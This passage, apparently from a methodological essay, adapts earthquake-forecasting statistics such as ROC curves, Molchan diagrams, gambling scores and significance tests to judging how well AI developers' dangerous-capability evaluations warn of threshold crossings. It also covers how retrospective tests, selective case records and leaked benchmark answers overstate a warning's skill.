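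The gain falls from 7.7 to 4.7 as the base rate rises, even though the alarms become much more credible. Someone who tracked only the gain might conclude that the evaluation was getting worse. A silence becomes less reassuring as the base rate rises. At a base rate of 10%, the chance of a crossing after a silence is 2.4%, which is higher than the chance before any test at a base rate of 2%.

A developer that is unsure of the base rate can still calculate a probability for a single window by using its average estimate. If it thinks 0.5% and 10% are equally likely to be the true figure, the average is 5.25%, and an alarm raises the probability of a crossing to 31%. This is higher than the 25% average of the two results in the table, because alarms are more common when the base rate is high. An alarm is therefore weak evidence for the higher base rate, raising the probability that it is correct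 from 50% to 62%.

The base rate may also change over time. The first assumption Gertsik and colleagues list for earthquake forecasting is that the process is stationary, meaning that the relation between signals and earthquakes stays the same, so past experience applies to the future. They grant that this is only approximately true of earthquakes and that a change of regime severely limits any forecast. The assumption is much less plausible for AI, because models improve between assessments and move closer to fixed thresholds.

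If a scorer ignores the trend, a worthless rule can appear to have skill. Suppose that the base rate is 0.5% in 1,000 early windows and 10% in 1,000 later ones, giving 5 crossings in the early period and 100 in the later one. A developer that raises no alarms in the early period and keeps its alarm on throughout the later one will catch 100 of the 105 crossings, a hit rate of 95%, with the alarm on in half of all windows. Its gain over the whole record is 1.9. But within each period its alarms do not separate windows with a crossing from those without, and its gain over the later period's own base rate is exactly 1. The Commission warns of the same error in seismology, where forecasters can easily inflate their apparent skill by comparing themselves with a reference that is too naive. A fair reference for AI alarms would be a forecast based on the trend in capabilities, which anyone could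 make without running the evaluation.

The table also assumes that the false-alarm rate stays fixed as the base rate rises, which is optimistic. As models approach a capability threshold, more of them will trigger an alarm without crossing it. If the base rate rose from 2% to 10% while the false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 30%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 8 to 2.7, and the probability of a crossing after an alarm would be 23%, about half the figure in the table. A false-alarm rate measured on last year's models may therefore be too low for this year's, which would make a developer that relies on it too confident in its alarms.

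## ROC curves, Molchan diagrams and tests with few events

A hit rate *H* and a false-alarm rate *F* describe an evaluation at one alert threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, neither rate can fall, because every model that set off an alarm before still does, and others may too. A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots *H* against *F* as the threshold changes, showing all the pairs of rates that the evaluation can achieve.

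### Building a ROC curve

Suppose a developer has tested ten models, and two of the assessments preceded a crossing. The table lists the models from the highest score to the lowest. Each row gives the results the developer would have had if it had set its alert threshold at that model's score.

| Score | Crossing? | Alarms | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarm fraction | True alarms, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
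| 88 | Yes | 1 | 50% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 81 | No | 2 | 50% | 12.5% | 20% | 50% |
| 76 | No | 3 | 50% | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| 70 | Yes | 4 | 100% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 63 | No | 5 | 100% | 37.5% | 50% | 40% |
| 55 | No | 6 | 100% | 50% | 60% | 33% |
| 49 | No | 7 | 100% | 62.5% | 70% | 29% |
| 41 | No | 8 | 100% | 75% | 80% | 25% |
| 30 | No | 9 | 100% | 87.5% | 90% | 22% |
| 22 | No | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

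With a threshold above 88 there are no alarms, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner, where both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, each crossing moves the curve up by a half and each quiet case moves it right by an eighth. The curve rises halfway up the left edge at a score of 88, moves right at 81 and 76, reaches the top at 70 and then follows the top edge to the right-hand corner. If scores were unrelated to crossings, the curve would on average follow the diagonal, where *H* equals *F*.

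The curve also shows that some thresholds are never worth using. At a threshold of 81, the developer catches 50% of crossings with a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. Tossing a coin before each assessment to choose between thresholds of 88 and 70 would give the same false-alarm rate on average and catch 75% of crossings.

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with a crossing has a higher score than a randomly chosen quiet case. A perfect evaluation has an AUC of 1, and a worthless one averages 0.5. Here the crossing has the higher score in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. With so few crossings, random scores would do at least this well about 9% of the time, because four of the 45 ways to place two crossings in a ranking of ten give an AUC of 0.875 or more.

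### What the area hides when events are rare

The area under the ROC curve gives equal weight to all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so nine-tenths of the weight falls on rates above 10%. At a rate of 10%, 86% of the imaginary developer's alarms are already false. Most of an evaluation's area can therefore come from false-alarm rates that nobody could tolerate.

Two evaluations, A and B, can have the same area under their ROC curves even though the curves have different shapes. For example, A's curve could rise in a straight line to a hit rate of 60% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, then run straight to the top right corner, while B's curve rises in a straight line to a hit rate of 100% at a false-alarm rate of 41%.

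| | Evaluation A | Evaluation B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Hit rate at *F* = 1% | 60% | 2.4% |
| Hit rate at *F* = 10% | 64% | 24% |
| Area up to *F* = 10%, share of maximum | 59% | 12% |
| True alarms at *F* = 1%, base rate 2% | 55% | 4.7% |

A developer that wants credible alarms should choose A, but the full area does not distinguish between the two. One remedy is a partial area, measured only up to the highest false-alarm rate anyone would accept. *Space-Time Clustering and Correlations of Major Earthquakes* uses a version of this, the area between the curve and the diagonal up to a chosen limit. The limit is a matter of judgement, and a scorer should set it before seeing the curves. A partial area also depends on fewer cases. In the ten-model table, only the top-scoring model affects the area up to 10%.

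The other common remedy is the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the positive predictive value) against recall (the hit rate). Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* that random guessing gives a flat line at the base rate, and that the area under the curve is the average precision. For the ten models, precision is 100% at the first crossing and 50% at the second, so the average precision is 75%, compared with 20% for guessing. With a base rate of 2%, evaluation A has a precision of 55% at a recall of 60%, while evaluation B's precision never exceeds 4.7%.

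A precision-recall curve is closer to what people responding to alarms experience, but it changes with the base rate, whereas a ROC curve stays the same as long as the evaluation separates the two kinds of case equally well. A scorer should therefore compare precision-recall curves only on the same set of cases, but can compare ROC curves more freely across different sets.

Neither curve guarantees a fair evaluation. Zhang and colleagues cite findings that class imbalance still affects ROC tests of spatial earthquake forecasts, and that a good precision-recall score does not show that an AI model outperforms even the most basic model in statistical seismology. Their review also contains the confusion over false-alarm rates described earlier. It defines the rate in words as a share of the quiet cases, but the formula beside it divides by the number of alarms, which would produce a different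 curve.

### The Molchan diagram

To plot a ROC curve, the scorer must divide time into windows and count the quiet ones. Weather forecasters can use natural units such as days. Kagan (2007) points out in *On earthquake predictability measurement* that earthquakes have no such time scale, so the choice of window is arbitrary. As windows get longer, more of them contain an event, until the forecaster trivially predicts every event and raises no false alarms. AI assessments have a similar problem when their timing follows the release schedule.

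The seismologist G. Molchan proposed an alternative in 1990. A Molchan diagram, also called an error diagram, plots the share of events missed, 1 − *H*, against the alarm fraction τ. A scorer can measure τ as a share of calendar time, without counting quiet windows. A forecaster who never raises an alarm misses every event and is plotted in the top left corner, while one who keeps the alarm on all the time is plotted in the bottom right. Random alarms fall on average along the diagonal between these corners, and good alarm rules fall below it, near the bottom left.

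To convert a ROC curve into a Molchan diagram, turn it upside down and replace each false-alarm rate with the alarm fraction:

τ = *F* + *p*(*H* − *F*)

When events are rare, the added term is small and the two diagrams are nearly mirror images. For the imaginary developer, whose base rate is 2%, a false-alarm rate of 10% becomes an alarm fraction of 11.4%. The gap is larger in the ten-model table, where the base rate is 20% and a false-alarm rate of 25% at a score of 70 becomes an alarm fraction of 40%. Molchan and Keilis-Borok (2008), in *Earthquake Prediction*, show that the curves are exact counterparts when the forecaster makes a new decision for each very short interval, because each interval has almost no chance of containing an event.

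Probability gain, *H*/τ, is the steepness of a straight line from the top left corner of the diagram to the developer's point. The imaginary developer's line drops by 80 percentage points over a width of 11.4, which gives the gain of 7.0. The steepness of the curve itself gives the gain for a single band of scores. In the example from the previous section, the curve first falls by 60 points over a width of 3.2 for the strong alarms, a gain of 19, and then by 20 points over a width of 8.2 for the marginal ones, a gain of 2.4. As the curve flattens, relaxing the threshold further adds little.

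Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, summarise the diagram with an area skill score, which is the area above the curve. It is 1 for perfect skill, 1/2 on average for random alarms and 0 for a rule that gets everything wrong. The score is closely related to the AUC:

area skill score = *p*/2 + (1 − *p*) × AUC

For the ten models, the area skill score is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.875, or 0.80. At a base rate of 2% it is almost identical to the AUC and has the same weakness, which is that it mostly reflects performance at alarm fractions high enough to exhaust the people responding.

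Some authors rescale the area so that random alarms score 0, which turns 0.80 into 0.60. Readers comparing two publications need to check which version each one uses. Molchan (2008), in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, shows that the rescaled area is closely linked to the largest gap between the curve and the diagonal. Both are unstable when there are few events.

### Gain or difference

Probability gain has τ in its denominator, so it can become very large or fall to zero when alarms are scarce. In the ten-model table, an alarm for the top-scoring model alone has a gain of 5, the highest possible at a base rate of 20%. If the top two models had swapped places, the gain would have been 0. A threshold of 70 catches both crossings but has a gain of only 2.5. A developer that chose the threshold with the highest gain would therefore miss one of the two crossings.

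Mohammadigheymasi, Mousavi and Pombo (2026), in *ANADEF*, mapped earthquake alarms in the Zagros mountains of Iran. Their test period contained 15 earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more. When they shrank the alarm to about eight of 18,000 map cells, or 0.044% of the area, a single earthquake inside those cells produced a gain of about 152, even though the alarm missed the other 14. They therefore chose thresholds by the difference *H* − τ rather than by gain.

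The difference runs from −1 to 1, and random alarms score 0 on average. Molchan and Keilis-Borok interpret it as the share of events caught beyond chance, since random alarms covering the same fraction τ would catch a share τ of events. For the ten models it is 0.40 at a threshold of 88 and 0.60 at 70, the threshold that catches both crossings. At their preferred setting for earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above, Mohammadigheymasi and colleagues caught 51 of 55 with alarms covering 28% of the region, a difference of 0.65. They had tuned the alarm on those same earthquakes, which inflates the result.

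The difference *H* − τ is closely related to *H* − *F*, a score that the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed in 1884 in response to Finley's tornado forecasts. Substituting the formula for τ gives *H* − τ = (1 − *p*)(*H* − *F*), so the two scores rank thresholds in the same order on the same cases.

The difference is stable, but it is not very sensitive to false alarms when events are rare. If the imaginary developer halved its false-alarm rate from 10% to 5%, *H* − τ would rise only from 0.69 to 0.74, while the gain would rise from 7.0 to 12.3. Molchan and Keilis-Borok show that a forecaster maximises the difference by raising an alarm whenever the gain exceeds 1. With a base rate of 2%, that means an alarm whenever the chance of a crossing is even slightly above 2%. The measure in effect treats a permanent alarm as being as bad as missing every crossing, and few developers would agree. Reporting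 *H* and τ themselves is safer, because a reader can calculate both the gain and the difference from them.

### The gambling score

All of these measures count every hit equally, although some crossings are much harder to foresee than others. The gambling score, which the seismologist Zhuang proposed in 2010, scales the reward to the risk the forecaster took. The forecaster bets one point on each call, at fair odds calculated from a reference model. If the reference probability of an event is *p*, a correct alarm wins (1 − *p*)/*p* points and a false alarm loses one. Correctly raising no alarm wins *p*/(1 − *p*) points, and a miss loses one.

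At a reference probability of 2%, a correct alarm earns 49 points. On average, someone who guesses will be right once in 50 tries and lose a point on each of the other 49, which leaves them even. At a reference probability of 50%, a correct alarm earns only one point, so a developer gains little by announcing a crossing that was already likely.

Over its 1,000 windows, the imaginary developer wins 784 points from its 16 hits and 18 from its 882 correct silences. It loses 98 points on false alarms and 4 on its four misses. The total is 700, or 0.70 per window, which equals *H* − *F*. The average gambling score always equals *H* − *F* when the reference probability is the same in every window and matches the base rate. The score adds new information only when some windows are riskier than others and the reference probabilities reflect those differences.

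This dependence on the reference is also the gambling score's main weakness. If the scorer sets the probability for a window at 1% instead of 2%, a hit earns 99 points instead of 49, and nobody can estimate the chance of a rare event that precisely. Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis*, object that the result also depends on how the scorer weights and divides up alarms, all of which researchers can adjust in either direction. They describe an earlier application to a Russian prediction method. Under a loose reading with six successful alarms, randomly cancelling some of the alarms had about a 0.01% chance of improving the score. Under a strict reading with two successes, that chance was 94%. They consider conclusions drawn from the hit rate and alarm fraction more reliable.

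### How much a few crossings can show

A good score may still be luck. Zechar and Jordan test a single alarm rule by asking how often random alarms covering the same fraction τ would catch at least as many events. If there are *N* events and random alarms catch each one with probability τ, independently of the others, the chance of *h* or more hits is

P(*h* or more hits) = Σ C(*N*, *k*) τ^*k* (1 − τ)^(*N* − *k*), summed from *k* = *h* to *N*

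where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* events from *N*. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if this chance is 5% or less.

Suppose a developer warned of all three crossings that have occurred. If its alarms covered a fraction τ of windows, the probability of doing this by chance is τ³, which is below 5% only if τ is below 0.05^(1/3), or 36.8%. A developer that kept its alarm on for 40% of windows could therefore warn of all three and still not show that it did better than chance. If it caught two of the three, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is 3τ² − 2τ³, so its alarms must cover less than about 13.5% of windows to pass the same test. With one hit out of three, the limit is 1.7%.

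| Crossings | Largest τ for significance, no misses | Largest τ for significance, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – |
| 2 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 37% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 55% | 34% |

The imaginary developer, with an alarm fraction of 11.4%, would pass with at least two hits in three crossings. Its true hit rate is 80%, so it has a 90% chance of doing so. But at a base rate of 2%, three crossings take 150 assessments on average, which is more than 12 years for a developer that checks four thresholds three times a year.

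The same calculation gives a significance threshold for the difference *H* − τ. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data*, used it to judge forecasts based on electrical signals in the ground in Taiwan. With five earthquakes, a difference above 0.46 is significant at any alarm fraction, but with three, the difference must exceed 0.63.

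Even after a long prospective test, a single event can decide whether a method passes. M8 is an algorithm that raises six-month alarms for great earthquakes in circles about 1,300 kilometres across. In 18 years of forward tests, from 1992 to 2009, it caught 10 of 18 earthquakes of magnitude 8.0 to 8.5, with an alarm fraction of 32.5%. Molchan and Romashkova calculate a 3.7% chance of doing so well by luck. But the alarm fraction depends on how often great earthquakes strike each region, which seismologists know only roughly. Their paper *Earthquake prediction analysis* (2010) allows for this uncertainty and gives an upper estimate of 6.4%. One more hit would lower that figure to 3.8%, below the usual 5% threshold, and one more miss would raise it to 9.4%.

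The test also assumes that events are independent. If one new model crosses thresholds for cyber attacks, biology and automated research in the same window, a single alarm covering all three could count as three hits, even though it is really one success. If the three crossings were treated as one event, the result would be significant only if τ were 5% or less.

Records without any errors need similar caution. If the true false-alarm rate is *F*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* quiet windows is (1 − *F*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record:

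upper bound on *F* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 10 quiet windows without a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. This upper bound falls to 9.5% after 30 windows and 4.9% after 60, and it is close to 3/*n* when the number of windows, *n*, is large. Half of the imaginary developer's alarms would be true if its false-alarm rate were 1.6%, but showing that the rate was this low would take more than 180 quiet windows without a false alarm. The corresponding lower bound on a hit rate after *n* hits and no misses is 0.05^(1/*n*), so three hits out of three are consistent with a true hit rate as low as 37%.

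### Reference models

These tests compare a developer with someone who raises alarms at random, which is a very weak baseline. Kagan notes that seismologists usually test predictions against a model in which earthquakes occur independently at a constant rate, although real earthquakes cluster. He adds that a weak baseline biases the result. A forecaster may beat this model just by knowing that earthquakes tend to follow other earthquakes.

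Zechar and Jordan found how much a better reference model matters when they examined a ten-year experiment in forecasting California earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. Their reference model assumed that future earthquakes would strike where past ones had, and neither a pattern-recognition method nor the national seismic hazard map performed significantly better. In the Zagros study, a map of past earthquake rates scored 0.61 on the rescaled area skill score, and adding a measure related to stress in the rock raised it to 0.69. The probability of such an improvement by chance was 1.2% or 5.7%, depending on how Mohammadigheymasi and colleagues shuffled the stress data to estimate it.

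Researchers often leave out this comparison. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 141 papers that used AI to forecast earthquakes and found that only 66.9% included any baseline, usually another machine-learning method or the constant-rate model. They describe a neural network with 13,000 parameters, published in *Nature*, that forecast where aftershocks would strike. Two other researchers later matched its results with a two-parameter formula.

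For AI alarms, an obvious reference rule is to raise an alarm at every new frontier release. In a hypothetical record of 60 windows, 12 contain a newly trained flagship model and the rest contain only minor updates. All three crossings occur in windows with a flagship. Raising an alarm for every flagship, without testing anything, catches all three with an alarm fraction of 20%. The gain is 5, the hit rate minus the alarm fraction is 0.80, and the binomial test gives a p-value of 0.8%, which looks like strong evidence of skill.

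Suppose an evaluation raises alarms for six of the flagships and none of the updates, and catches all three crossings. Compared with random alarms across all 60 windows, τ is 10% and the chance of catching all three is 0.1%. Compared with random alarms among the flagships alone, τ is 50% and the chance is 12.5%. The evaluation may well be useful, since it caught as many crossings as alarms for every flagship would have, with half the alarms, but three crossings are too few to show that it adds anything to the release calendar.

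An extrapolated trend is a stronger reference. A scorer could use public results on general benchmarks to estimate the chance of a crossing in each window, then redefine the alarm fraction as the share of expected crossings that falls under alarm. Molchan shows that in earthquake prediction, only this kind of weighting puts every form of uninformed guessing on the diagonal. The weighting also corrects the score of the worthless rule from the previous section, which kept its alarm on for the later half of the record and had an apparent gain of 1.9. That rule caught 95% of crossings, but the later windows also contained 95% of the expected crossings, so its weighted alarm fraction is 95% and its gain is 1.0. The scorer has to build the trend model for each window using only data from before that window. Otherwise the reference benefits from hindsight, and an evaluation made without hindsight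 may seem to have no skill.

### Warnings issued as probabilities

A developer that publishes probabilities can be scored without an alert threshold. Its forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, crossings should follow about 10% of its 10% forecasts. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated but never shows which windows are more likely to contain a crossing.

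The Brier score also rewards forecasts that separate the cases. It is the average of (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If the imaginary developer forecasts 14% after an alarm and 0.45% otherwise, it scores 0.0177, compared with 0.0196 for a constant forecast of 2%. The improvement is only about 10%, even though an alarm raises the probability sevenfold, because quiet windows dominate the average.

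The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident errors much more than the Brier score does. If a crossing occurs, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% have nearly the same Brier score, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic penalties are 6.6 and 13.3 bits with base-2 logarithms. A forecast of zero has an infinite penalty. The logarithmic score therefore suits dangerous events, for which the difference between "unlikely" and "practically impossible" may determine whether anyone prepares.

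Kagan describes a version that compares the forecast with a reference model by averaging log₂(*q*/*p*) over the events that occurred. Each term is the logarithm of a probability gain, so an average of one bit means that the forecaster typically doubled the probability of the events. The imaginary developer scores 2.8 bits for each crossing it warned of and −2.1 bits for each one it missed, an average of 1.8 bits. This corresponds to a probability gain of about 3.5 over the base rate, counting both hits and misses.

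## How retrospective tests overstate a warning's skill

A scorer can calculate a gain, an area or a p-value from any table of alarms and events, however it was compiled. Most such tables come from retrospective tests, in which a researcher applies a warning rule to events that have already happened. In a prospective test, the researcher fixes the rule, then waits for events. Retrospective tests are faster and cheaper, but a researcher who knows the outcomes can adjust almost anything to fit them, often without noticing.

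A sound retrospective test has five steps that guard against this:

1. Define the event, including its size and time window, before looking at how the alarms performed.
2. Freeze the rule, including every adjustable number in it.
3. For each date in the record, give the rule only the data that existed on that date.
4. Include cases in which nothing happened, and select them in the same way as the cases with an event.
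5. Score the rule once, on held-out cases that played no part in its design.

Researchers usually split the record into a learning period, which they use to choose the warning rule, and an evaluation period. If they adjust the rule after seeing the evaluation result and then score it again on the same period, they are using the evaluation period as a second learning period.

### Choosing the best of 210 rules

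Some large earthquakes follow years of unusual quiet in the surrounding area. Seismologists tested whether this quiet gives a useful warning in the Kurile–Japan subduction zone. If a place had no earthquake of magnitude 5 or more for a set number of years, their rule raised an alarm within a set distance of it for a set number of years. They tried 210 versions of the rule, with quiet periods of 7 to 13 years, distances of 50 to 100 kilometres and alarms lasting 4 to 8 years. They scored each version on the same eight earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 to 8.5 from 1988 to 2014.

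Fifteen versions beat random alarms at the 5% significance level, with probability gains of 1.5 to 2.3. Chance could explain many of these results, because up to about ten of 210 worthless versions would pass the same test on average. Versions with similar settings also raise nearly the same alarms, so one coincidence can make many of them pass together.

The seismologists therefore split the record into halves with four earthquakes each. When they chose the best versions on the later half and tested them on the earlier half, the gain stayed at about 2. When they chose on the earlier half instead, many versions had gains above 3 there, but most did much worse on the later half. The group with the highest average gain on the earlier half had the lowest on the later half, often below 1, which is worse than random alarms.

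Versions in that group required at least 12 quiet years before an alarm. Three of the four earthquakes in the learning period had followed a lull that long, so these versions had a hit rate of 75% with few alarms. Only one of the next four earthquakes followed such a lull, and the hit rate fell to 25%. The least selective versions caught three or four earthquakes in each period, and their gains fell only slightly.

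The seismologists conceded that their rule had failed formal validation, but they still thought a gain of about 2 was probably real, partly because the versions that did best on all eight earthquakes were mostly not the strictest ones. This is plausible, but the gain held up when the settings were chosen from later earthquakes and tested on earlier ones. Anyone using the rule would have to choose settings from past earthquakes and apply them to future ones, and most of the versions chosen in that order did badly.

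The first step, defining the event, also caused trouble. The seismologists left out the magnitude 9.1 Tohoku earthquake of 2011 because the lull before it had lasted over 20 years, and their method could not detect quiet periods of 15 years or more. They explained this openly and suggested that anyone who objected could treat the target as earthquakes below magnitude 8.5. If a version of the method caught all eight remaining earthquakes with alarms covering 65% of the area and period, the chance of doing this well by luck would be 3.2%. If Tohoku counted as a ninth earthquake and a miss, the chance would rise to 12%, and the result would no longer be statistically significant.

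### Alarms with unclear terms

Announcing alarms in advance should prevent this kind of adjustment, but only if each announcement is specific enough to be proved wrong. Reverse Tracing of Precursors (RTP) is an algorithm that looks for chains of smaller earthquakes, then checks the area around each chain for other suspicious patterns. Its alarms typically last nine months. RTP attracted international news coverage in 2003, when its developers claimed to have predicted two large earthquakes. They went on to email their alarms to colleagues before the outcomes were known.

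Zechar and Zhuang (2010), in *Risk and return*, scored the 29 alarms announced up to early 2009. This is the Russian method whose gambling score, as described earlier, depended on whether six alarms or two had succeeded. The difference comes from four disputed alarms:

- The developers first presented one alarm in July 2003 as a retrospective success for an earthquake that had struck in May. They later claimed that it had also predicted a magnitude 8 earthquake in September, although they had never said how long the alarm would last.
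- A memo about California gave no time window and no definition of the target earthquake, and used phrases such as "preparing for a major earthquake". A magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck in December 2003.
- An alarm in Italy required a magnitude of at least 5.5 on one scale. An earthquake in the area measured 5.2 on that scale but 5.7 on another.
- Because of a delay in the data, the developers did not declare one alarm for Japan until after the earthquake.

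Zechar and Zhuang counted all four alarms as hits under a loose reading. Under a strict reading, they counted the Italian alarm as false and set the other three aside.

| | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms scored | 29 | 26 |
| Hits | 6 | 2 |
| False alarms | 23 | 24 |
| False-alarm ratio | 79% | 92% |
| Hits expected by luck | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Gambling score | +84.4 | −4.15 |

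Zechar and Zhuang used past earthquake rates to calculate each alarm's probability of success, and the sum of these probabilities is the number of hits expected by luck. On the strict reading, RTP did about as well as someone who knew only how often earthquakes strike each area. On the loose reading it looks far better, but 80 of its 84 points come from the California memo and the late alarm for Japan.

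Seven target earthquakes struck outside any alarm, including the one at L'Aquila. Zechar and Zhuang did not count these as misses, because RTP's developers had never claimed that the absence of an alarm meant no earthquake was coming. This is fair to the developers, but people who relied on RTP for warnings would count them as misses. Of the ten target earthquakes whose status nobody disputes, the alarms covered three.

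### Shuffling the earthquakes

Even when the alarms are clear, the scorer has to estimate how many hits luck would produce. One common method holds the alarms fixed, shuffles the dates of the earthquakes many times and counts how many earthquakes fall within an alarm each time. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, showed that a rule requiring almost no knowledge of seismology can pass this test.

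Their rule predicts that every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more will be followed by another at least as large within 50 kilometres and 21 days. They applied it to a global catalogue of 2,013 such earthquakes from 2000 to 2004. They excluded any success that came within 21 days after a larger earthquake in the same area, because large earthquakes nearly always have aftershocks. The rule still had 85 successes. In 1,000 shuffles, the same alarms never had more than 48 successes, so the p-value was below 0.1%.

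The test goes wrong because shuffling the dates breaks up clusters of earthquakes but leaves the alarms where the real clusters were. If the earthquakes had happened on the shuffled dates, the rule would have raised its alarms immediately after each shuffled earthquake instead. The test therefore compares the rule's real performance with that of alarms the rule would not have raised. As with the weak baselines that Kagan criticised, the low p-value shows only that earthquakes cluster.

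Luen and Stark recommend keeping the earthquakes as they happened and comparing the forecaster's predictions with those of a simple rule. If the simple rule raises too many alarms for a fair comparison, the scorer can toss a biased coin after each earthquake to decide whether the rule raises an alarm. Luen and Stark make the same criticism of an early test of M8, the algorithm for predicting great earthquakes. In 1999, its developers and their colleagues claimed to have predicted four of five such earthquakes around the Pacific with more than 99% significance, but their calculation ignored the clustering of earthquakes in time.

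### Studying only systems that collapsed

The fourth step, which is to include cases in which nothing happened, is easy to skip because disasters leave better records than quiet periods do. Ecologists and climate scientists study critical transitions, which are sudden changes such as the collapse of a coral reef or the end of a glacial period. In theory, a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations should grow (rising variance) and each measurement should become more similar to the one before (rising autocorrelation). Researchers have looked for these two signs in the records of systems that went through a critical transition.

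In *prosecutors fallacy*, Boettiger (2012) recalls telling his doctoral supervisor, Alan Hastings, that searching historical records for changes might select ones that happened by chance, and that the selection itself might make a warning seem to have preceded them. The two tested the idea in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) by simulating a population with two stable states. Random fluctuations occasionally pushed the population from one state to the other, but conditions stayed the same, so it never moved closer to a tipping point.

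Boettiger and Hastings kept only the runs in which the population had collapsed. They measured variance and autocorrelation over a moving window before each collapse, and calculated how consistently each measure rose. They then did the same for all the runs together. The collapsed runs showed rising trends much more often, even though their underlying risk had never changed. Every one of these trends was a false positive, because a researcher would have inferred an approaching tipping point where there was none. The result is a shift in the whole distribution of trends, so it does not give a single false-alarm rate that would apply to other systems.

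The prosecutor's fallacy in the title means mistaking the probability of the evidence if the accused is innocent for the probability that the accused is innocent given the evidence. A researcher who studies only collapses can estimate how often a signal precedes one, but can't estimate how often the signal is a false alarm.

Another ecologist, Drake, suggested that if the pattern appears before chance collapses, forecasters could use it to predict them. Boettiger and Hastings replied in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013). They simulated 20,000 runs of the same population model and of a second model with only one stable state, which cannot collapse. This time they selected runs with an unusually large fluctuation, which in the second model meant one about 3.6 standard deviations from the resting point. Rising trends appeared before these fluctuations in both models.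 Large fluctuations are rare but happen quickly, so the steps leading up to one mostly go in the same direction. This raises both variance and autocorrelation, whether or not a collapse follows.

Studies that include cases without a crash or other critical transition find many false alarms. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that variability rose before every known crash in the markets it covers, but it also describes seven strong rises with no crash afterwards. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signals but never have a critical transition.

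Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared five honeybee colonies that collapsed after a mite infestation with five that survived. They calculated each indicator for each date using only the temperatures recorded by then. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in both groups, and the areas under the ROC curves ranged from 0.32 to 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The best indicator was a fall in average temperature. They chose the alert threshold that best separated the two groups, but at that threshold the detailed temperature data eventually set off an alarm in all five survivors as well as all five colonies that collapsed. A researcher with records from only the collapsed colonies would have reported a perfect hit rate without seeing the false alarms.

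### The same errors with AI capability warnings

A developer that has seen only a few crossings can easily find a benchmark that would have warned of them. Suppose there have been three crossings, and the developer searches 100 benchmarks, each of which would have raised an alarm in 20% of windows. A benchmark unrelated to the crossings has a 0.8% chance of catching all three. If all 100 are unrelated to the crossings and independent of each other, there is a 55% chance that at least one catches all three. That benchmark will have an apparent gain of 5, but the developer should expect it to catch only 20% of later crossings. Real benchmark scores are correlated, which reduces the effective number of tries, but trying several alert thresholds for each benchmark increases it again.

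Leaked benchmark answers invalidate the third step because a model trained on them has information during the test that it should not have. In the earlier example, the capability threshold is a score of 70 and the alert threshold is 58. A model that would score 50 on new questions should not set off an alarm. But if its training data contained the answers to 30% of the questions and it remembers them all, it will score 65 and trigger a false alarm.

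Leaked benchmark questions can also make a warning look better than it is. Later models have had more chance to train on a published benchmark, and crossings are also more likely among later models. Leaks would therefore raise scores around the time of the crossings, even if the benchmark measured nothing relevant. Questions that the developer has kept private, or questions written after the model's training ended, avoid this problem.

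A subtler form of hindsight occurs when a researcher retests an old model with today's supporting software. The model may do much better than it could have when it was new, so the researcher may wrongly conclude that the evaluation would have given a warning.

Leaving out models that scored high but did not cross a threshold is like studying only collapsed systems. A researcher who examined only the imaginary developer's 20 crossings would correctly find 16 hits, a rate of 80%. The researcher would find the same rate if the developer had also raised an alarm in 80% of quiet windows, which would make the alarms worthless. Leaving out only some of the false alarms is also misleading. If only eight of the 98 had ever become public, 16 of the 24 known alarms, or 67%, would have been true, compared with 14% of all alarms. The researcher needs a list of every model the developer tested, drawn up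 without regard to what happened next.

Shuffling the dates of crossings would repeat the error that Luen and Stark describe. If a new generation of models tends to cross several thresholds within a few months, a developer could raise an alarm for every other threshold as soon as a model crossed the first. This rule would seem skilful compared with randomly shuffled crossings, even though it involves no testing beyond what confirmed the first crossing.

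### When past cases are all there is

Researchers who rely on retrospective tests can reply that they have no alternative for very rare events. Nobody can run experiments on the end of a glacial period, and the imaginary developer would have to wait more than 12 years for three crossings, by which time its evaluations would be obsolete. Decisions about current models have to be based on the evidence available now.

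This is a good reason for using past cases, but not for skipping the steps, most of which are still possible with few events. Past records are also much better for measuring false alarms than hits. Three crossings in 150 assessments leave 147 quiet windows. If a frozen rule raised an alarm in 15 of them, its false-alarm rate would be about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 16%. Even if the rule caught all three crossings, its true hit rate would still be very uncertain. A retrospective test can therefore show that a rule raises too many alarms to be useful, even when it can't show that the rule catches crossings.

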